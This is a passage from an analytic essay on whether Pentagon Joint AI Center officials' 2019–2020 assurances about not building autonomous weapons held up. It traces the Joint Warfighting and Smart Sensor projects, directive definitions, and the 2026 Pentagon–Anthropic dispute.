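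Sea Mob shows how far such technology can move from its original purpose. The Center for Public Integrity traced the boats' vision system to engineers who had worked on the sensors of NASA's Mars rovers. The Navy first wanted the system to protect ships from suicide attacks like the one on the USS Cole in 2000. After a successful test in 2014, a Pentagon office redirected it toward possible offensive uses. But the engineers had to do years of new work to make it recognize ships at sea, and officials had to decide to put it on boats that could carry guns.

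Foster (2019), a former Pentagon weapons engineer, draws a harsher conclusion in *Of Course the Pentagon Is Pursuing Autonomous Killer Robots*. He compares the military to someone who makes gunpowder, barrels and triggers while denying any plan to make rifles. The comparison is unfair to the Center's projects, because image recognition has many more uses outside weapons than a trigger does. Foster is more persuasive on ATLAS. He argues that the system must filter out most of what is in view to be useful, so the soldier decides only whether to shoot at what it has already picked.

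The wildfire project was at least two steps from an autonomous weapon, since someone would have had to connect the software to a gun and then let it choose what to shoot. The Pentagon also did not need the wildfire project to start developing software that finds targets, because it already had Project Maven.

### Where the readings part

The two sides accept most of the same facts and disagree on three points:

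- What counts as an autonomous weapon. Jette's turret, shooting five targets that a person has approved, looks semi-autonomous under the directive, because the person selected them. Breaking Defense thought it closer to a human-supervised autonomous weapon, and Russell said that the algorithm would be making the firing decisions.
- Whose work the assurance covered. If Shanahan spoke only for the Center and Maven, ATLAS is no evidence against him. If he spoke for the whole Pentagon, as he did in his March speech about "free-will" machines, the Army's plans matter, and Smith's statement about senior reviews supports him better than any list of the Center's projects.
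- How long "right now" lasts. Shanahan gave no date. As a report on the work under way in February 2019, the phrase needed to hold only for that month. A listener who took "nowhere close" as a forecast would have expected years, and the Center's first large combat project was due to begin that October.

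## Whether the Joint Warfighting mission broke the assurances

Shanahan had announced the combat project in August 2019, and that December Deasy called it the Center's "first lethality project". Nothing on the public record shows that the Center went on to build a system that chose its own targets and attacked them, so the project did not contradict what Shanahan had said about full autonomy. But by the summer of 2020 combat was the Center's main business, and it was no longer accurate to describe the Center as an office for helicopter repair and wildfire maps.

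### Where "first lethality project" came from

Deasy used the phrase in an interview in Aitoro's *DoD’s top IT official talks AI, JEDI, and how to win over*, where he said the Center was ready to start "our first lethality project in the joint war fighter targeting space". He gave the project one sentence, between an update on maintenance and disaster relief and a mention of a health project.

The wording was Deasy's, and he had talked this way before Shanahan took over. Gruss (2018), in *A new AI center could help these two organizations*, quotes him as saying that AI would be a partner "first and foremost, from a lethality standpoint". The Pentagon calls almost anything useful in combat "lethality", so "targeting", which concerns choosing what to attack, is the more informative word in the December interview.

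Press reports have differed on whether the project was to start in 2020 or 2021, but the Pentagon's budget papers confirm that the Joint Warfighting initiative was to begin in fiscal year 2020. The published interview gives no year. In January 2020 Atherton, who covers military technology, quoted the same sentence with the words "next year" in it, and ExecutiveGov (2020) picked up the story that month. A reader in January would naturally take "next year" to mean 2021, but Deasy had spoken in December, so he meant 2020. The headline of one version, C4ISRNET's *Pentagon will start figuring out AI for lethality in 2020*, has the right year, and Defense Daily's *DoD CIO Details Plans To Stand Up Initial JEDI Cloud By Mid-February* lists the project among Deasy's AI plans for 2020.

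### What the mission covered

Arlo Abrahamson, the Center's spokesman, gave Atherton a list of five areas:

- **Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2).** This is the Pentagon's plan to connect the services' sensors, commanders and weapons, so that an Army battery could fire on something an Air Force drone had seen. Nextgov's *JADC2 tops Pentagon’s artificial intelligence efforts* (2020) calls it a "patchwork quilt of platforms".
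- **Autonomous ground reconnaissance and surveillance.** Unmanned vehicles would find their own way around while looking for the enemy. A scout robot need not carry a weapon.
- **Accelerated sensor-to-shooter timelines.** As in Shanahan's list of August 2019, the aim was to fire sooner after spotting a target.
- **Operations center workflows.** Software would take over some of the routine work of a command post, such as sorting reports and passing on requests.
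- **Deliberate and dynamic targeting.** AI would help staff choose what to attack, either in a plan drawn up beforehand (deliberate) or when a target turns up during an operation (dynamic).

Targeting comes closest to the definition of an autonomous weapon, which depends on who selects the target. Abrahamson said the Center wanted AI to help "manage information so humans can make decisions safely and quickly in battle". Atherton took this to mean that people would remain responsible for any lethal action, a reasonable inference that goes a little beyond the quoted words. In January 2020, the Center had not yet decided whether its "first lethality project" would be a robot, a sensor system or logistics software.

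The budget papers support Shanahan's account of how early the work was. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (March 2019) describes only a cyber initiative in its plans for fiscal year 2020. That same month, Shanahan told senators that the Center was still framing the problem for its combat initiative.

A year later, the Defense Information Systems Agency (2020) included Joint Warfighting and listed one of the mission's aims as "the autonomous application of systems, sensors, and targeting solutions". This is the hardest official phrase to reconcile with the assurances, because it could describe software that acts on targets by itself. The agency did not explain it. But the work planned for that year was a survey of existing tools and data, and a platform to combine operational and intelligence information. Identifying, tracking and targeting would come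 in "future AI enabled workflows" built on the platform.

### Artillery and the kill chain

One early project sped up artillery support, in which infantry radio coordinates to a howitzer crew miles away and the crew fires. Groll (2019), in *The Pentagon's AI Chief Prepares for Battle*, reports that Shanahan counted the project among the "lower consequence missions" the Pentagon was using to try out AI.

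It is strange to describe faster artillery support as low-consequence work. In his interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Shanahan gave surveillance, disaster relief and predictive maintenance as examples of lower-consequence work. Such artillery support isn't an autonomous weapon if soldiers choose the target and fire the gun, but a wrong coordinate can drop a 155mm shell on the wrong people. If this was low-consequence work, the public had less reason to find it reassuring that the Center was starting with such projects.

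In May 2020 the Center took on the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton for Joint Warfighting. The GSA (2020), the federal government's purchasing agency, announced a five-year order worth up to $800 million for AI products to "support warfighting operations". According to the Department of Defense, Deasy put the Center's entire budget for fiscal year 2020 at $268 million, and the Center's acting director soon admitted that it would not spend the full $800 million.

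Shanahan retired at the end of that month. FedScoop's *Military's AI hub is ready to think about war* reports that on his last day he said testing was paramount because the Center's products would be used in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. FedScoop paraphrased him, so his exact wording is uncertain. The article says the Center would not "immediately" turn to killer robots and would start with things like faster communications. Shanahan also acknowledged that some NATO members suspected the American effort of leaning too far toward lethal weapons.

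The kill chain remark is consistent with his 2019 statement that full autonomy was nowhere close. Software can speed up several steps in the chain while people keep the decision to attack. Still, the remark would have been much less reassuring to reporters in February 2019.

### Mulchandani's version of the assurance

On 8 July 2020, Nand Mulchandani, the Center's acting director, told reporters that it was spending more that fiscal year on Joint Warfighting than on all its other mission initiatives combined, according to C4ISRNET.

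He then gave an assurance much like Shanahan's. According to VentureBeat, he said that "many of the products we work on will go into weapons systems", but that "none of them right now are going to be autonomous weapon systems". He added that the Center was "still governed by 3000.09" and "nowhere near" the case everybody jumped to. The qualifier "right now" remained after the change of director. The appeal to Directive 3000.09 was weaker than it sounded, because the directive regulates autonomous weapons but does not ban them.

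In one respect, Mulchandani was more open than Shanahan had been in early 2019. He said at the outset that the Center's work would go into weapons, and only then denied that the weapons would be autonomous. A listener was therefore unlikely to think that the Center did only rescue work.

Mulchandani also announced that the Center's flagship combat project was about to enter testing. He called it "very tactical edge AI", meaning software that runs close to the fighting, such as on a vehicle or aircraft, instead of in a distant data center. He did not name the project but promised it would have human operators and full human control. VentureBeat called it one of the Center's first lethal AI projects. It may have been the project Deasy had in mind, though Mulchandani is not quoted as saying so.

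The only combat product he named was the fire support cognitive system, which the Center was developing with the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory and an Army communications office. It would sort incoming messages and put the urgent ones first. This was probably the artillery work that Groll had described. Mulchandani called such products "cognitive assistance", and as he described it, this one did not select targets.

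### The Smart Sensor drone project

The best-documented hardware project is Smart Sensor, which was meant to put AI aboard surveillance drones. The Center's joint warfighting directorate worked on it with the Air Force Research Laboratory and the drone maker General Atomics. Munoz reports in *JAIC Smart Sensor plays key role in USAF advanced ISR pod prototype* that the partners flew a prototype computing pod on an MQ-9 in North Dakota, and that the Center helped with software for detecting objects in video. Mulchandani discussed the partnership at a briefing on 10 September 2020.

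That November the Center gave General Atomics a contract worth up to $93.3 million. Rivers (2020) reports that the government committed $13 million at the start and that work was to run until March 2023. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Awarded Smart Sensor Contract* (2020), the AI would recognize objects, control the aircraft's sensors and "direct autonomous flight".

Abrahamson told Defense Daily that Smart Sensor would reduce the bandwidth a drone needs. A drone normally sends all its video to the ground, but with Smart Sensor it could send pictures only when something was in the frame. Eventually the AI would also direct some phases of flight, so that the drone could continue its reconnaissance when the link to its pilot was unreliable.

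Smart Sensor comes closer to a lethal autonomous weapon than anything else the Center disclosed. The MQ-9 Reaper can carry missiles, and the Center was paying for software to let it recognize objects and fly partly by itself. But neither Abrahamson nor General Atomics described any connection between the software and the weapons. A drone that keeps looking for trucks after losing contact is scouting autonomously, and it would be an autonomous weapon if it also picked a truck and fired.

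Critics could reasonably say that this left the Center only one step from building lethal autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon's definition of such weapons depended on that step, and there is no public evidence that the Center took it.

### Groen's turn to warfighting

Lieutenant General Michael Groen of the Marine Corps became director in October 2020. On 24 November he told reporters that AI was about "generating essential warfighting advantages", according to Nextgov's *JAIC focuses on warfighting capabilities*. He called his plan "JAIC 2.0". He said he wanted AI in "every aspect of our warfighting and business operations", according to Defense Daily.

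Groen described the Center in more warlike terms but expected it to build less itself. He planned to send teams to help other parts of the military understand their data and find suitable AI. He said that, because its budget was limited, the Center might do best to put those groups in touch with a contractor. The Defense Information Systems Agency (2021) also expected the Center to start planning the transfer of its Joint Warfighting work to the services and other Pentagon bodies. Under these plans, an assurance about what the Center was building would cover less and less of the AI it helped bring about.

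### When a tool that proposes targets becomes a weapon

Suppose a drone films 200 vehicles. Software marks five as likely rocket launchers and ranks them, and an officer looks at the pictures and decides which vehicles to attack. This tool would fit the "targeting" part of Joint Warfighting. The table shows how the tool's status under the 2012 directive, which still applied in 2020, depends on what the officer does next.

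| What the officer does | Status under the directive |
|---|---|
| Picks one launcher and orders a howitzer crew to fire at it | The tool is not an autonomous weapon |
| Picks one launcher, and a connected weapon tracks and hits it | Semi-autonomous weapon |
| Watches while the system picks and fires, and can stop it | Autonomous weapon, human-supervised |
| Switches the system on and leaves it to pick and fire | Autonomous weapon |

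A person selects the target in the first two rows, so neither would have broken Shanahan's assurance. Attacking rocket launchers, as in the last two rows, would ordinarily have needed the senior review, because supervised weapons were exempt only when used for defense.

The original tool would count as an autonomous weapon only under a definition that treats the software's shortlist as the selection of a target. One argument for such a definition is that the officer never considers the 195 vehicles the software left out, and may have only seconds to judge the five that remain. *Defining Autonomy*, the later paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, would go part of the way toward this definition by treating target-selecting software as a weapon system in its own right. But if every shortlist counted as a selection, much ordinary intelligence software would count as an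 autonomous weapon, and the term would no longer distinguish machines that attack on their own.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished in Task & Purpose between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling the kill chain". Everything the Center described in public was support, but how the military uses a tool can turn support into control. An officer who approves every suggestion without looking, for example, is formally in the first row of the table but in practice close to the third. The United States' *Review of potential military applications of related technologies* (2020), a statement to United Nations talks, makes a similar point about the law of war, whose requirements depend on "how weapons or tools are being used".

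### What the Center did not disclose

The public record covers aims and contracts well but has little on results. Mulchandani said many products would go into weapons systems, but he did not identify the weapons or the flagship project. Accounts of the Smart Sensor flight omit how often the software found the right objects or raised false alarms. The Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Community Growing, Transitioning* (2020) names products already in use, but these are for predicting engine failures, helping to fight wildfires and anticipating supply problems.

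Spending on Joint Warfighting is also hard to trace, because the Defense Information Systems Agency gave only one research figure for the whole Center, $183.8 million for fiscal year 2020. The Center may also have had classified projects. No published design or test confirms the claim of "full human control", so only its officials' statements support it. None of this is evidence that the Center was secretly building autonomous weapons.

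### From the merger to the events of 2026

In 2022 the Pentagon merged the Center into its new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, so nobody could hold the Center to Shanahan's assurance any longer. The merger does not affect whether he was accurate in 2019.

Project Maven matters more, because Shanahan's February 2019 remark named it alongside the Center. The Office of the Secretary of Defense requested $250.1 million for Maven in fiscal year 2021. When Shanahan spoke, Maven's software marked objects in video. O'Brien (2026) later described it in *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic* as a project to "analyze drone footage and target weapons".

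That September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covered the hearing for Military Times, which linked the story to Maven and the war with Iran. These events support the campaigners who had said that the human role would shrink gradually and that denying full autonomy missed the point, though they do not falsify a 2019 statement about Maven "right now".

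Shanahan returned to the subject in February 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", but the Pentagon would not accept Anthropic's terms.

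Shanahan wrote on social media that people might expect him to side with the Pentagon, given his history with Maven and Google, but that he was "sympathetic to Anthropic's position", more so than he had been to Google's in 2018. He wrote that Anthropic was "not trying to play cute here" and called its limits "reasonable". He said that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", least of all in fully autonomous weapons.

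His position in 2026 is weak evidence that his caution in 2019 was sincere. He was now opposing his old employer and had no office to protect, but he was speaking seven years later and about a different technology. His argument had also changed little. In 2019 he said full autonomy was "nowhere close", and in 2026 he said the models were "not ready". Both are judgments about the state of the technology, and neither commits him to opposing fully autonomous weapons once they work.

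Human Rights Watch reported in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered Anthropic labeled a "supply chain risk" on 27 February. It also wrote that a January Pentagon memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The dispute with Anthropic cannot show what the Center was building in 2019, but it does show why critics wanted more than an official's description of current work. The Pentagon still said it did not want lethal autonomous weapons, but it would not let a supplier hold it to that.

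Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth plans an Autonomous Warfare Command and that each service is to set up its own component. The plan is evidence of the Pentagon's ambitions in 2026, but the Center had been gone for four years by then, and Shanahan had never promised that the military would stay away from autonomy.
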